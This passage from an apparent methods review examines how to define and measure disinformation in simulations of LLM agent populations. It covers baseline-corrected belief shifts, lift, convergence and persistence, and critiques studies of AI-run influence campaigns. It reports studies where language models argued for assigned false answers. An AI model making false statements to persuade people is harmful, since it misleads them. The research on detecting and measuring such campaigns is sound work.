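Rambod and colleagues describe experts who make cautious statements early in an epidemic that fit the limited evidence. Years later, people come across the same statements without their context and draw the wrong conclusion. If disinformation is defined only by its effects, a responsible statement can become disinformation long after it was made. Attaching a date and a population to each verdict keeps the earlier and later verdicts from contradicting each other, although some will still find it odd that the statement's status changes.

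Finally, the user has to decide whether harm counts as disinformation only when somebody is behind it. Weatherall and O'Connor pointed out that sincere and insincere senders can mislead people in the same way, which is a reason not to require somebody behind the harm. Rambod and colleagues, who are more concerned with the response, would reserve legal and technical sanctions for content that has a misleading function, and meet honest but harmful communication with education and efforts to restore trust. Whether to require agency therefore depends partly on what the user will do with the classification.

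Depending on how the user treats agency and what the expected values average over, the schema has three versions:

- The actual-effect version replaces the expected values with what happened in one episode and what would have happened in that episode without the campaign.
- The dispositional version averages over a range of populations and settings that the user considers normal. A campaign can qualify even if it had no effect on a particular occasion.
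- The functional version adds to the dispositional one that the campaign exists, or persists, because it raises $M$. This may be by design or by selection, as in Fallis's account. Rambod and colleagues propose a similar combination for single pieces of content.

Outcome measurements are enough to apply the actual-effect and dispositional versions of the definition. The functional version also requires information about the campaign's history, which measuring the population's beliefs cannot provide.

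### Seven test cases

The table gives the verdicts when $M$ is error, the average distance between the agents' credences and the truth. For a false claim, this is the average credence. "Yes" means the campaign, report or rumour is disinformation.

| Case | Actual effect | Disposition | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading campaign fails | No | Yes, if it would mislead normal populations | Yes, on the same condition |
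| A sincere false rumour spreads | Yes | Yes | Only if it persists because it misleads |
| A true health campaign produces consensus | No | No | No |
| A true report divides people | Only if error rises overall | Only if error normally rises | Only if error normally rises and this explains why the report exists or persists |
| A campaign preserves an existing error | Yes, if the error would have shrunk | Yes | Yes, if this is why the campaign exists or persists |
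| A population drifts into error unaided | No | No | No |
| Two campaigns cancel out | Depends on which messages the comparison leaves out | Yes for a campaign that misleads by itself | Yes for such a campaign, if it exists to mislead |

In Abath's example of a failed campaign, a mechanical fault causes a Formula 1 crash, and the campaign tries to convince the sport's mechanics that the driver was to blame, using selected radio excerpts, leaked criticism of the driver and hints that the mechanics are biased. It has no effect on Leo, an experienced mechanic who understands the cars too well to be persuaded. Abath still classifies the campaign as disinformation because it would produce ignorance in normal conditions.

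A simulation can partly answer the objection that the dispositional version is impossible to refute because its user can always imagine a more gullible audience. Researchers can specify the normal populations in advance and run the campaign on all of them. They also have to decide whether the size of a campaign is part of $D$. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, 80 campaign agents had a detectable effect on a population of 200, but 20 agents with the same position did not. The small campaign has the same disposition as the large one if $D$ is just the position and the arguments for it, but it may be harmless if $D$ includes the number of agents. Under every version, a lie too crude for any reasonable audience to believe does not count as disinformation, which Rambod and colleagues think is the right result.

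The actual-effect version can seem unfair to people who spread a false rumour sincerely. Weatherall and O'Connor imagine someone who claims that sunspots are mainly responsible for climate change, knowing this to be false, and a listener who believes the claim and repeats it. This version treats the two speakers alike if each telling does enough damage, even though the listener meant well. El Mawas's distinction helps here, because calling the content harmful does not accuse everyone who repeats it of the activity of disinforming.

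The functional definition classifies rumours by why they persist. A rumour that survives because it misleads, like the theory on the conspiracy website in Fallis's example, has a misleading function, while a mistake that spreads for a week and disappears after a correction does not. In a simulation, the two kinds of rumour could produce identical belief curves, so a researcher would need to record what agents gain by repeating them.

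Suppose next that an accurate vaccination campaign brings nearly everyone to the same true belief. If $M$ is error, it falls, so the campaign is not disinformation under any of the three versions. If $M$ is instead the loss of diversity in stances, the campaign is disinformation under all of them, because the agency designed it to produce agreement. This is a strong reason not to treat convergence as harmful in itself.

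A defender of the convergence measure could reply that a consensus produced by hundreds of undisclosed AI agents is objectionable even if it is correct. He et al. share part of this worry, because people on a platform cannot distinguish such a consensus from a genuine one. The objection has some force, but it concerns the method of persuasion, and the spread of stances would shrink in the same way if everyone had read the evidence and thought it over. Detecting the difference would take another measure, perhaps of how well the agents can explain what they now believe. Abath's argument suggests one reason to care about this, since he thinks that people who understand how something works are harder to mislead about it.

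A true report can also divide people who all reason correctly. Suppose a vaccine is safe, and everyone in a population starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is. A health agency truthfully reports that it has found no sign of harm. Half the population trusts the agency, and puts the chance of such a report at 90% if the vaccine is safe and 20% if it is not. The other half suspects the agency of issuing reassurances when it has something to hide, and puts those chances at 40% and 80%. By Bayes' rule, the trusting half raises its credence to 0.82 and the suspicious half lowers its credence to 0.33.

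The average distance from the truth has fallen from 0.50 to 0.42, so the report is not disinformation if $M$ is error. The variance of stances has risen from 0 to about 0.24, so the report can be disinformation under the actual-effect version if $M$ is variance. The functional version also requires that the report exists or persists because it divides people.

Weatherall and O'Connor discuss several models in which fully rational agents diverge on the same evidence. They conclude that each side can say the evidence misled the other, so calling it misinformation may express little more than the speaker's background beliefs. A simulation's designer can avoid this problem when the truth is known, by checking which side moved away from it. But on topics such as abortion or gun control, where much of the dispute is about values, the designer is often just another party to the disagreement.

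The measured effect of a campaign that preserves an existing error depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose that average credence in the claim that smoking is harmless starts at 0.70 and would fall to 0.40 as evidence accumulates, but a campaign keeps it at 0.70. A researcher who compares the end with the start finds no effect, while one who compares the end with the same population left alone finds that the campaign increased error by 0.30. El Mawas uses the tobacco industry's campaign to make a similar point. The scientists it backed only had to stop people from forming true beliefs, not create new false ones. Abath quotes the historian Peter Burke, who writes that disinformation "both maintains ignorance and depends on ignorance for its success".

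The case is harder if no new evidence was on its way, so that the error would have lasted anyway. Under the actual-effect version, the campaign then did no harm, which is correct in that the population lost nothing on this occasion. But it seems strange that the same campaign should be disinformation only if somebody happened to be about to correct the error. The dispositional version can still count the campaign as disinformation, because its normal conditions can include the arrival of corrective evidence.

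A population can end up with false beliefs without any disinformation campaign. Akbar and colleagues' Llama 4 Scout agents, for example, drifted to almost complete disbelief in a claim. If the claim had been true, nearly all of them would have been wrong, but there was no campaign to remove, so no version of the definition would count this as disinformation. Weatherall and O'Connor describe a similar problem among humans, in which scientists keep citing retracted papers as though they were reliable. In that case, a researcher could at least ask what would happen if the retracted papers were removed.

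Leaving such a large error unlabelled may disappoint anyone who wants a collective definition because they care about the population. But calling an error disinformation attributes it to a source, and a measure of accuracy can record the error without doing so. The schema attributes harm to whatever its user removes, so a reasonable verdict depends on a reasonable choice of $D$. Letting $D$ be everything the agents wrote, and comparing them with agents who never talked, would bring this case under the definition, but it would also classify the entire conversation as disinformation.

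Two opposed campaigns can cancel out. Suppose that average credence in a false claim would be 0.40 with no campaign, 0.60 with only a campaign for the claim and 0.20 with only a campaign against it. With both, it is 0.40. Removing both campaigns leaves credence at 0.40, so that comparison shows no effect. Removing only the campaign for the claim lowers credence to 0.20, so that campaign is disinformation even under the actual-effect version. The population is no worse off than it would be with neither campaign, but it has lost the improvement that the campaign against the claim would have brought by itself.

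This method of removing one campaign at a time can fail when both campaigns mislead in opposite directions. If one campaign exaggerates a quantity that the agents are estimating and the other understates it, their effects can cancel out and leave the average estimate correct. Removing either campaign then makes the average less accurate, so each appears beneficial. Testing each campaign by itself, as the dispositional version can, shows that both mislead.

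Two opposed campaigns can change individual agents' credences even when they leave the average unchanged. They could have produced outcome B in the ten-agent example, where average credence is 0.40, the same as in the run without a campaign. In outcome B, five agents are at 0 and five are at 0.8, but without a campaign each would have been at 0.3 or 0.5.

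## Shifts in average belief, compared with a population left alone

The simplest measure of a campaign's effect is the change in a population's average belief. If $x_i^t$ is the stance of agent $i$ in round $t$, the mean stance of $N$ agents is

$$\bar x^{\,t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i^{\,t}$$

The raw shift is the mean stance at the end of a run minus the mean stance at the start. Drift is the raw shift in a run without a campaign, which should be matched to the campaign run by using the same agents, network and starting stances. Subtracting drift from the campaign run's raw shift gives the baseline-corrected shift, which estimates how much the campaign changed the mean stance.

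In the ten-agent example, the mean stance on the false claim starts at 0 in every run.

| Run | Final mean stance | Raw shift | Corrected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | -0.2 | -0.2 (the drift) | 0 |
| Outcome A | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Outcome B | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0 |

Someone with only the raw shifts would underestimate the first campaign's effect by a third. They would also credit the second campaign with making the population more sceptical of the false claim, although average belief would have fallen just as far without a campaign.

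### Why populations move by themselves

Averaging over runs removes only random drift, and much of the drift is systematic. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about twelve topics, from vaccination to whether Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky. The agents usually moved towards a position that depended on the topic and the model, often within the first round. In most of the six models tested, this pull influenced agents more than their partners' arguments did.

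When Brockers and colleagues further trained one model on messages expressing a particular opinion about climate change, the drift shifted towards that opinion. Training is therefore a likely source of drift. Some models also tended to agree with whatever statement they were given, so the wording of a claim can affect drift too.

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) shows how much the correction can matter. Its 50 agents all ran on Llama 3.2 and read one another's opinions for ten rounds. Up to ten "biased" agents always held the most favourable opinion, +2 on a scale from -2 to +2. The others started at -1, 0 or +1 and could change their minds. Berjawi and colleagues ran each condition 15 times and reported the raw shifts of the agents who could change. The last column subtracts the shift without any biased agents.

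| Topic | Shift with no biased agents | Shift with ten | Corrected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.92 | 1.15 |

The biased agents appear to have had the least influence on AI regulation in the raw shifts, but the most after correction. This does not establish that agents are easier to persuade about AI regulation, because the scale ends at +2. On the other three topics, the population covered roughly a third of the distance to that limit without the biased agents, which left them less room to shift beliefs further.

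Average belief about climate change shifted by 0.61 with two biased agents and by 0.77 with none. The corrected shift is therefore -0.16, which may well be noise, but it does not fit Berjawi and colleagues' conclusion that even two biased agents move a population towards their position.

### Two published formulas

Nasim and Fay call their corrected measure advantage. It is the difference between the two populations' mean stances in the same round:

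$$A^t=\bar x^{\,t}-\bar x^{\,t}_{\text{null}}$$

The subscript "null" marks the matched no-campaign run. A positive advantage means the population accepts the claim more than it would have without the campaign. The formula omits the starting means because matched runs start from the same state.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, a simulator of influence campaigns, use a measure called directional lift. For one attitude and one pair of runs lasting $T$ steps, it is

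$$L=q\left[\left(\bar x_T^{\text{active}}-\bar x_0^{\text{active}}\right)-\left(\bar x_T^{\text{baseline}}-\bar x_0^{\text{baseline}}\right)\right]$$

The active run includes the campaign and the baseline run does not. The sign $q$ is +1 if the campaign aims to raise the attitude and -1 if it aims to lower it.

Both formulas give 0.6 for outcome A if its campaign was meant to promote the claim. If the campaign was meant to discredit the claim and backfired, the advantage is still 0.6, but the lift is -0.6. Advantage therefore shows which way the population moved, and lift shows how far the campaign's designer succeeded, but neither measures harm.

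Lift can also compare populations that start from different means, but it assumes that both would have drifted equally far without a campaign. This assumption can fail when agents move towards a shared opinion. Probine and colleagues fitted a model of such movement, and for Llama 3.1 on climate change they estimated the shared opinion at 0.68 and the movement at about 31% of the remaining distance per step. Such a population would gain about 0.21 in one step from a mean stance of 0, but only about 0.02 from 0.6. Starting both runs from the same state avoids this problem.

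### Eight claims with matched baselines

Nasim and Fay applied the advantage measure to eight claims, using the 30 agents, 25 campaign rounds and eight quiet rounds described earlier. One campaign agent, which they call the proponent, was instructed to argue for the claim. They call its opponent the challenger. Each could deliver 250 messages, each to one randomly chosen agent.

Each claim had 20 runs without a campaign and 16 runs each with the proponent alone, the challenger alone and both together. These account for 544 of the study's 992 runs. The rest tested message timing and network structure.

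Three claims were false or mostly false: that the MMR vaccine causes autism, that 5G networks damage health, and that approved genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks. Three were contested, one about remote work, one about social media and teenagers' mental health, and one about whether economic growth can be separated from carbon emissions. The two well-supported claims were that nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity per unit of energy, and that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality.

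Without a campaign, mean stance fell by 0.15 on the vaccine-autism claim and rose by 0.15 on the claim about child mortality. The starting stances were the same for every claim, so the difference came from how the model responded to the claims. Populations drifted towards accepting well-supported claims and rejecting false ones, and slightly towards rejecting contested ones. Nasim and Fay screened candidate claims to obtain a variety of drifts, so the range from -0.15 to +0.15 partly results from their selection.

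When both campaigns addressed the vaccine-autism claim, drift made up about two fifths of the raw change in mean stance. This implies that mean stance fell by roughly 0.37 in total, with the campaigns contributing about 0.22.

Even after correction, the direction of the effect depended mostly on the claim, not on the campaign agent's instructions. At the end of the quiet rounds, no campaign condition had raised acceptance of any of the three false claims, while every condition had raised acceptance of the two well-supported claims, including those where only the challenger sent messages. The challenger's advantage figure was +0.08 for nuclear safety and +0.21 for vaccination, although its instructions should have produced negative values. The two campaign agents moved the population in opposite directions only on the contested claims.

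A campaign's measured effect also depended on what the other side did. On the claim about growth and emissions, Nasim and Fay held the number of messages constant and varied when each side sent them. The proponent's advantage ranged from 0.03 when both sides sent late to 0.15 when the proponent sent early and the challenger late. In the estimated results, for every pair of schedules, at least one side could have done better by changing its own, and this held in 81% of statistical resamples. But when numerical agents received the same deliveries, neither side could gain by switching if both sent late.

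### Campaign agents that argue the other side

What the campaign agents wrote partly explains the challenger's odd results. Nasim and Fay had another model classify every campaign message by the side it argued, without telling the model which agent had written it. On the vaccine-autism claim, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the claim was false. In these messages, the proponent typically refused to argue that the vaccine causes autism and then debunked the idea.

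The proponent asserted the 5G claim in only 7% of its messages and hedged in 55%. The challenger was supposed to dispute well-supported claims, but it argued for the benefits of vaccination in 58% of its messages and for the safety of nuclear power in 22%. On the contested claims and genetically modified food, both agents followed their instructions in 76% to 100% of messages.

The population received hardly any messages defending the false claim, because both campaigns, including the vaccine-autism proponent's, debunked it. A researcher who looked only at the instructions would describe the proponent as a disinformation campaign, and might wrongly report that the population had resisted disinformation, or even that disinformation had made its beliefs more accurate.

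This weakens one practical advantage of message-level definitions in a simulation, because the experimenter can label messages in advance only if someone wrote them in advance or the campaign agent follows its instructions. A definition based on effects classifies this case better, since the messages did not increase belief in the false claim. But it would classify the case the same way if the proponent had argued skilfully for the claim and convinced nobody. Average belief therefore does not distinguish a failed attempt to mislead from a refusal to try, which are different findings about a model's safety.

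Refusal probably does not explain everything, because the nuclear-safety challenger raised acceptance even though only 22% of its messages argued for the claim. Its criticisms may have been weak, or any message about nuclear power may have prompted the agents to think further about the claim and move towards the model's usual position. Nasim and Fay's no-campaign runs cannot separate these explanations because they contain no campaign messages. Runs with neutral messages of similar length would help.

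Other models and settings produce far fewer refusals. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) measured whether models tried to persuade a simulated listener, regardless of whether they succeeded. Many models often tried, even on topics such as incitement and radicalization. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for assigned answers to questions and made false statements in 51% of conversations. They did so more often when the assigned answer was false. A researcher therefore has to check the messages again for each model and claim.

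### Ten thousand simulated civilians

IO Factory makes the same kind of comparison in a much larger population. Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two campaign designs. Each run contained 10,000 "civilians", whose attitudes the program stored as numbers from 0 to 10. One run in each pair also had 1,000 campaign accounts and a manager that guided them. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, while the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

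The average lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. On a stance scale from -1 to +1, these lifts would be about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07. All three were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

These figures depend heavily on a rule that Olejnik and colleagues set before the runs. When a civilian encounters a message, a language model acts as judge and rates the message's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, along with its own confidence. The program then changes the civilian's attitude by

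$$\Delta=p\,\tau\,u\,r\,\lambda\,d\,\gamma$$

Here $p$ is the judged persuasiveness, $\tau$ the civilian's trust in the source, $u$ a weight for that civilian, $r$ a weight for repeated exposure, $\lambda$ an update rate for the attitude, $d$ the direction of the message and $\gamma$ the judge's confidence. The program keeps the result between 0 and 10.

If $p=0.6$, $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\gamma=0.8$ and the remaining factors are 1, one message moves the civilian's belief by 0.024 points. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the movement to 0.048, even though the message and the judge's rating of it stay the same. Over a whole run, the lift would also roughly double, though the limits of the scale and changes in what civilians later post or see could alter this.

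The rule also fixes the answers to some questions that researchers might want to study about persuasion. If none of the weights is negative, a message can only move a civilian in the direction it argues, so no civilian can react against it. The rule also reduces the weight of a repeated item, to $r=\max(\rho_{\min},\rho^n)$ after $n$ earlier exposures. With $\rho=0.5$, the second exposure counts half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much, until the weight reaches $\rho_{\min}$. A finding that repetition had diminishing returns would therefore only restate this assumption.

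So a positive lift is nearly guaranteed once enough civilians encounter messages that the judge rates as relevant and supportive of the campaign. The small p-values show that the simulator reliably produces a lift, not that people are easy to persuade. The simulation does determine some things that the rule doesn't, such as what the campaign accounts write, which civilians see it and how the judge rates it. Olejnik and colleagues likewise present the lifts as results under declared assumptions, not as estimates of real-world persuasion.

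Their exposure records may also help explain why the lift for public institutions was larger. The program changed a civilian's trust in institutions after 90.4% of the exposures it processed, compared with 33.5% for trust in Russia and 29.3% for eating insects, and the average change was also larger. The campaign about institutions had only one aim, while the other campaign was divided between two. The higher lift therefore does not establish that trust in institutions is especially fragile.

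Trust in Russia and support for eating insects are also attitudes, which are neither true nor false. A campaign could raise either one by the same amount with accurate information, false information or a mixture of the two.

### Changes in the share of opponents

He and colleagues, mostly at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, measured population change by the share of agents on each side instead of an average score. They gave 200 agents the profiles of Reddit users and added 80 campaign agents that argued against each topic's initial majority for 50 rounds. A model classified each agent's posts as for the topic, against it or without a clear stance.

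The table compares the final shares with those in a population without campaign agents. The last column shows the corresponding change in mean stance towards the campaign's side, counting the three categories as +1, -1 and 0.

| Topic | Campaign's side | Share on that side without campaign | Share with campaign | Change in points | Change in mean stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 | 0.210 |
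| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 | 0.638 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 | 0.045 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 | 0.315 |

The increase in the share opposed to feminism is one agent in 200. The share in favour fell by 4 points, but nearly all of that shift was to the group with no clear stance, so the share of opponents does not reflect it. The mean reflects it only because an unclear stance is counted as neutral, and an agent whose posts reveal no position may still have one.

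The Brexit runs again show why a no-campaign comparison is needed. Opposition was the most common stance at the start, but by the end of the run without campaign agents, only 11% were against and 81% had no clear stance. Comparing the campaign run with its starting state would have attributed some of that change to the campaign.

He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the existing consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their figures do not obviously support this. Without campaign agents, 89.4% ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, so by this measure the consensus on capitalism was stronger. They give no intervals for these shares, which makes it hard to judge how much the results would vary between runs.

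### What an average conceals

As outcome B has already illustrated, a corrected shift of zero does not mean that a campaign left everyone's beliefs alone. A measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance can detect changes that the mean misses. For two populations of equal size, it is the smallest average distance that agents would have to move to turn one set of stances into the other. To calculate it, list both sets from lowest to highest, pair them in order and average the absolute differences:

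$$W_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x_{(i)}-x^{\text{null}}_{(i)}\right|$$

The parentheses around $i$ indicate sorted order. Outcomes A and B are both at a distance of 0.6 from the no-campaign run, so the two campaigns changed the distribution by the same amount. In outcome A all the differences have the same sign, while in outcome B half are positive and half are negative, so they cancel out in the mean.

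This distance is never negative, so random differences between runs increase it and do not average out as they do in a corrected mean. Researchers would need to know how far apart two runs without a campaign usually end up before attributing a distance of 0.6 to the campaign.

A shift in the population mean also doesn't show which agents moved. When Nasim and Fay divided the population into two communities sorted by opinion, the challenger's effect on the claim about growth and emissions shrank from -0.087 to -0.032. Most agents in one community already rejected the claim and had little room to move further, while the more accepting community barely responded. The proponent raised the mean stance of the rejecting community by about 0.25, and most of the change across the population came from that community.

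Finally, a mean does not describe how spread out beliefs are. Without a campaign, the variance of beliefs fell in all of Nasim and Fay's populations, whichever way the mean drifted. In Probine and colleagues' fitted models, adding the pull towards a shared opinion greatly improved predictions of the mean but barely changed the error in predicting the variance.

### Whether the effect lasts

A corrected shift applies to one moment, so two campaigns with the same advantage on their last day can have very different lasting effects. Nasim and Fay define persistence as the fraction of the advantage that remains after $T'$ quiet rounds:

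$$\rho_{\text{pers}}=\frac{A^{T+T'}}{A^T}$$

Suppose outcome A is the state at the end of its campaign. After some quiet rounds, the mean stance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, while in the matched no-campaign run it falls from -0.2 to -0.3. The mean stance has dropped by three quarters, but its advantage over the no-campaign run has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.4, so persistence, the share of the advantage that remains, is 0.67. Measuring persistence this way requires continuing the no-campaign run through the quiet rounds.

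The persistence ratio is unreliable when the initial advantage is small. For example, if an advantage of 0.02 rises to 0.03 by chance, the ratio is 1.5. For outcome B, the ratio is undefined because the initial advantage is zero, even if the changes to individual beliefs are permanent. Reporting both advantages alongside the ratio lets readers identify these cases.

Nasim and Fay write that the effect did not move back towards zero during the quiet rounds on any of the eight topics, but their more detailed results are less uniform. On genetically modified food, the proponent's advantage peaked near round 4 and disappeared by the end of the quiet rounds. The proponent's small effect on 5G also faded, while the challenger's effects on both topics lasted. On vaccination and child mortality, acceptance was still rising in all three campaign conditions when the messages stopped.

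Lasting effects are perhaps unsurprising in this design. During the quiet rounds, an agent's starting opinion is the main thing in its prompt that could draw it back, while the campaign has already influenced many of the other opinions it reads. People also forget arguments and encounter unrelated news, so eight quiet rounds are weak evidence of how long an effect would last in people.

He et al. tested whether the effect persisted by removing the 80 campaign agents from the abortion discussion at different times. Final opposition was 1 point higher than without a campaign when the agents left at step 10, and 5.5 points higher when they left at step 30. They infer that beliefs become self-sustaining once a campaign has lasted long enough.

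The design makes that inference uncertain. If the comparison uses the shares at the end of the 50 steps, the first population had 40 steps to recover and the second only 20. Suppose every effect fades by 5% per step. Then 13% of it remains after 40 steps and 36% after 20, so the later withdrawal would appear to leave a more durable effect even though both fade at the same rate. The longer campaign may also have had a larger effect to begin with.

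Their descriptions of the step-30 withdrawal are also hard to reconcile. In one place, they say it was statistically equivalent to keeping the agents until step 50, which would mean the effect had not faded at all. But the increase of 5.5 points is less than half the 12.5 points that the full campaign produced on the same topic in the four-topic experiment. Measuring opposition at each withdrawal, and again after the same number of steps without the agents, would show how much of the effect each population kept.

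## Belief convergence and loss of diversity

Convergence is a fall in the spread of agents' stances, and it can happen while the population's average belief stays the same. Agents who start far apart and all finish at 0 have converged, and so have agents who start far apart and all finish at 0.9. If every agent moves up by 0.3, the population has come closer to accepting the claim but has not converged, because the distances between agents have not changed.

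A campaign can reduce the diversity of opinions without shifting their average. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) models each person's opinion as a number influenced by a language model's output. Final opinions varied least when that output was close to the population's initial mean.

### Measures of spread

The usual measure is the variance of stances, or its square root, the standard deviation:

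$$V^t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^t-\bar x^{\,t}\right)^2$$

Entropy works with categories. If $p_k$ is the share of agents in stance category $k$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

This measure is 0 when all agents are in one category and highest when they are spread evenly across all categories. Researchers can also count clusters, placing two neighbouring stances in separate clusters if the gap between them exceeds a chosen limit. The table shows these measures for the ten-agent example.

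| Measure | Start | No campaign | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Entropy, one category per stance value | 2.32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy, three categories (below, at or above 0) | 1.52 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clusters, gap limit 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clusters, gap limit 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Variance falls from 0.32 to 0.04 both in outcome A and without a campaign, so the campaign explains none of the convergence. It only shifts the view the agents converge on from mild rejection of the claim to mild acceptance. Real simulations also need to be compared with a run without a campaign, since Nasim and Fay's populations lost 29–45% of their variance without one.

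Variance also falls when agents cluster near one end of the scale. On a scale from -1 to +1, a population with mean stance $m$ has a variance of at most $1-m^2$. If a campaign raises the mean to 0.9, the variance can be at most 0.19, even if the agents never influence one another.

Entropy ignores the distance between categories. If each stance value is its own category, entropy is the same in outcome A, where the agents nearly agree, as in outcome B, where they are far apart. Entropy also depends on how the researcher defines the categories. With three categories, the campaign behind outcome A appears to have caused convergence, because it moved every agent to the same side of 0.

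Brockers and colleagues use entropy differently, to measure how uncertain one agent is. An agent that is sure of a neutral answer and an agent torn between all the answers both have an average score of 0, but the second has much higher entropy. A population of agents like the second would have no variance in its average scores, and a researcher could mistake their shared uncertainty for a shared opinion. In three of the six models Brockers and colleagues tested, neutral scores came mainly from uncertain agents.

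The number of clusters can be used to classify a simulation's final state. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) calls the outcome consensus when all agents share a view, polarization when they gather at two opposing poles, and fragmentation when there are more than two clusters. But the count depends on the gap limit. The example's starting population forms five clusters under one limit and a single cluster spanning most of the scale under another.

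Time to consensus is the first round after which the spread stays below a chosen threshold. If the standard deviation starts at 0.57 and falls by a fifth each round, it takes five rounds to get below 0.2 and eleven to get below 0.05. Some populations never reach the threshold, and leaving those runs out makes consensus look faster than it is.

### The first language-model results

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues measured the mean of agents' final opinions, which they called "bias", separately from the standard deviation, which they called "diversity". Ten agents, all running on GPT-3.5, held opinions on a scale from -2 to +2 and discussed 15 topics with a known answer, from global warming to whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. Each topic had a true framing, which stated the accepted view, and a false framing, which stated the opposite. Two agents started at each of the five points on the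 scale, so bias was initially 0 and diversity was 1.49.

In some runs, the prompt also told agents to favour information that supported their beliefs (weak confirmation bias) or to believe only that information (strong confirmation bias). The table gives averages over the 15 topics for agents that remembered every exchange.

| Framing | Confirmation bias | Final bias | Final diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
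| False | None | -1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | -0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | -0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | -0.10 | 1.52 |

Without confirmation bias, diversity fell by more than half under both framings. The agents converged about equally in the two cases but ended much nearer the correct answer when they were rejecting a falsehood. Chuang and colleagues suggest that training may have prepared the model to refute false statements more than to endorse true ones.

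They call the result under strong confirmation bias fragmentation, in line with numerical models, but a diversity of 1.52 is almost exactly where the agents started. The agents seem to have stayed apart because they were instructed, roughly, to do so, and these figures give no sign that discussion created new divisions.

Two further tests cast doubt on discussion as the cause of the convergence. When agents gave ten opinions in a row without reading anyone else's, their answers also tended to move towards the truth. When all ten agents began at +2 on the claim that global warming is a hoax, they ended at -1.3, although averaging their opinions would have left them at +2. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also reports that opinions moved outside their starting range in some model families but not in others.

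### Agreement on a question without an answer

Agents' tendency towards accuracy cannot explain convergence on a question that has no accepted answer. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion. The other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and could move its own opinion one step on a seven-point scale.

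Some populations discussed the statement that the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship, and others discussed the statement that it is not. Both Mistral and Llama 3 populations came to agree with whichever statement they were given. A researcher who used only one wording might have concluded that language models hold a view about identity over time. Time to consensus can also mislead. After 100 iterations, some agents in the Mistral populations were still switching between mild, ordinary and strong agreement, so a strict test would find no consensus even though nobody disagreed.

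The preprint attributed this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The journal version, Cau and Pansanella (2025), *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, instead describes an asymmetry: agents accept opinions more readily when those opinions are more favourable to the statement. The revised account fits better, because if agents accepted every opinion equally often, those in favour would move down about as often as those against moved up, and the population would gather near the middle. With the asymmetry, an agent at 2 moves up after meeting one at 5, but the agent at 5 tends to stay at 5.

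The answer format also affects how much opinions converge. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), 18 agents discussed whether a project should get full, partial or no funding. Most populations reached consensus when agents had to choose one of these three options, but opinions stayed more varied when agents could answer freely.

Compromise was common even when agents could answer freely. In populations of Llama 3 agents that started evenly split between full and no funding for a neutral item, 82% ended up favouring partial funding, which none of them had proposed at the start. Most Mistral agents ended in the "no funding" category, but some of this apparent agreement came from agents who declined to name an amount, since they were counted in the same category.

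### Separating social influence from a model's default

Agents can converge because they persuade one another or because they all return to the opinion their model tends to give, and the spread falls either way. Brockers and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in September 2026, separate the two causes with an equation for how far agent $i$ moves after an exchange with agent $j$. Its two main terms are

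$$\Delta x_i=\alpha\,(x_j-x_i)+\beta\,(b-x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the interaction, $b$ is the default opinion on the topic and $\beta$ is the pull towards it. In the full equation, these effects fade over the rounds. It also includes a tendency to agree with any statement and an effect of whichever opinion came first. To detect the tendency to agree, Brockers and colleagues asked each agent about both a statement and its negation. An agent with a settled opinion should reverse its answer, so saying yes to both is a sign of this tendency.

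Suppose two agents start with beliefs of 0.8 and -0.4. If there is no default and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other ($\alpha=0.25$), they end at 0.5 and -0.1. If they don't interact and each moves halfway toward a default of -0.6 ($\beta=0.5$), they end at 0.1 and -0.5. The gap between them halves from 1.2 to 0.6 in both cases, but the mean stays at 0.2 in the first and falls to -0.2 in the second. The spread alone therefore cannot show whether interaction or the default caused the convergence.

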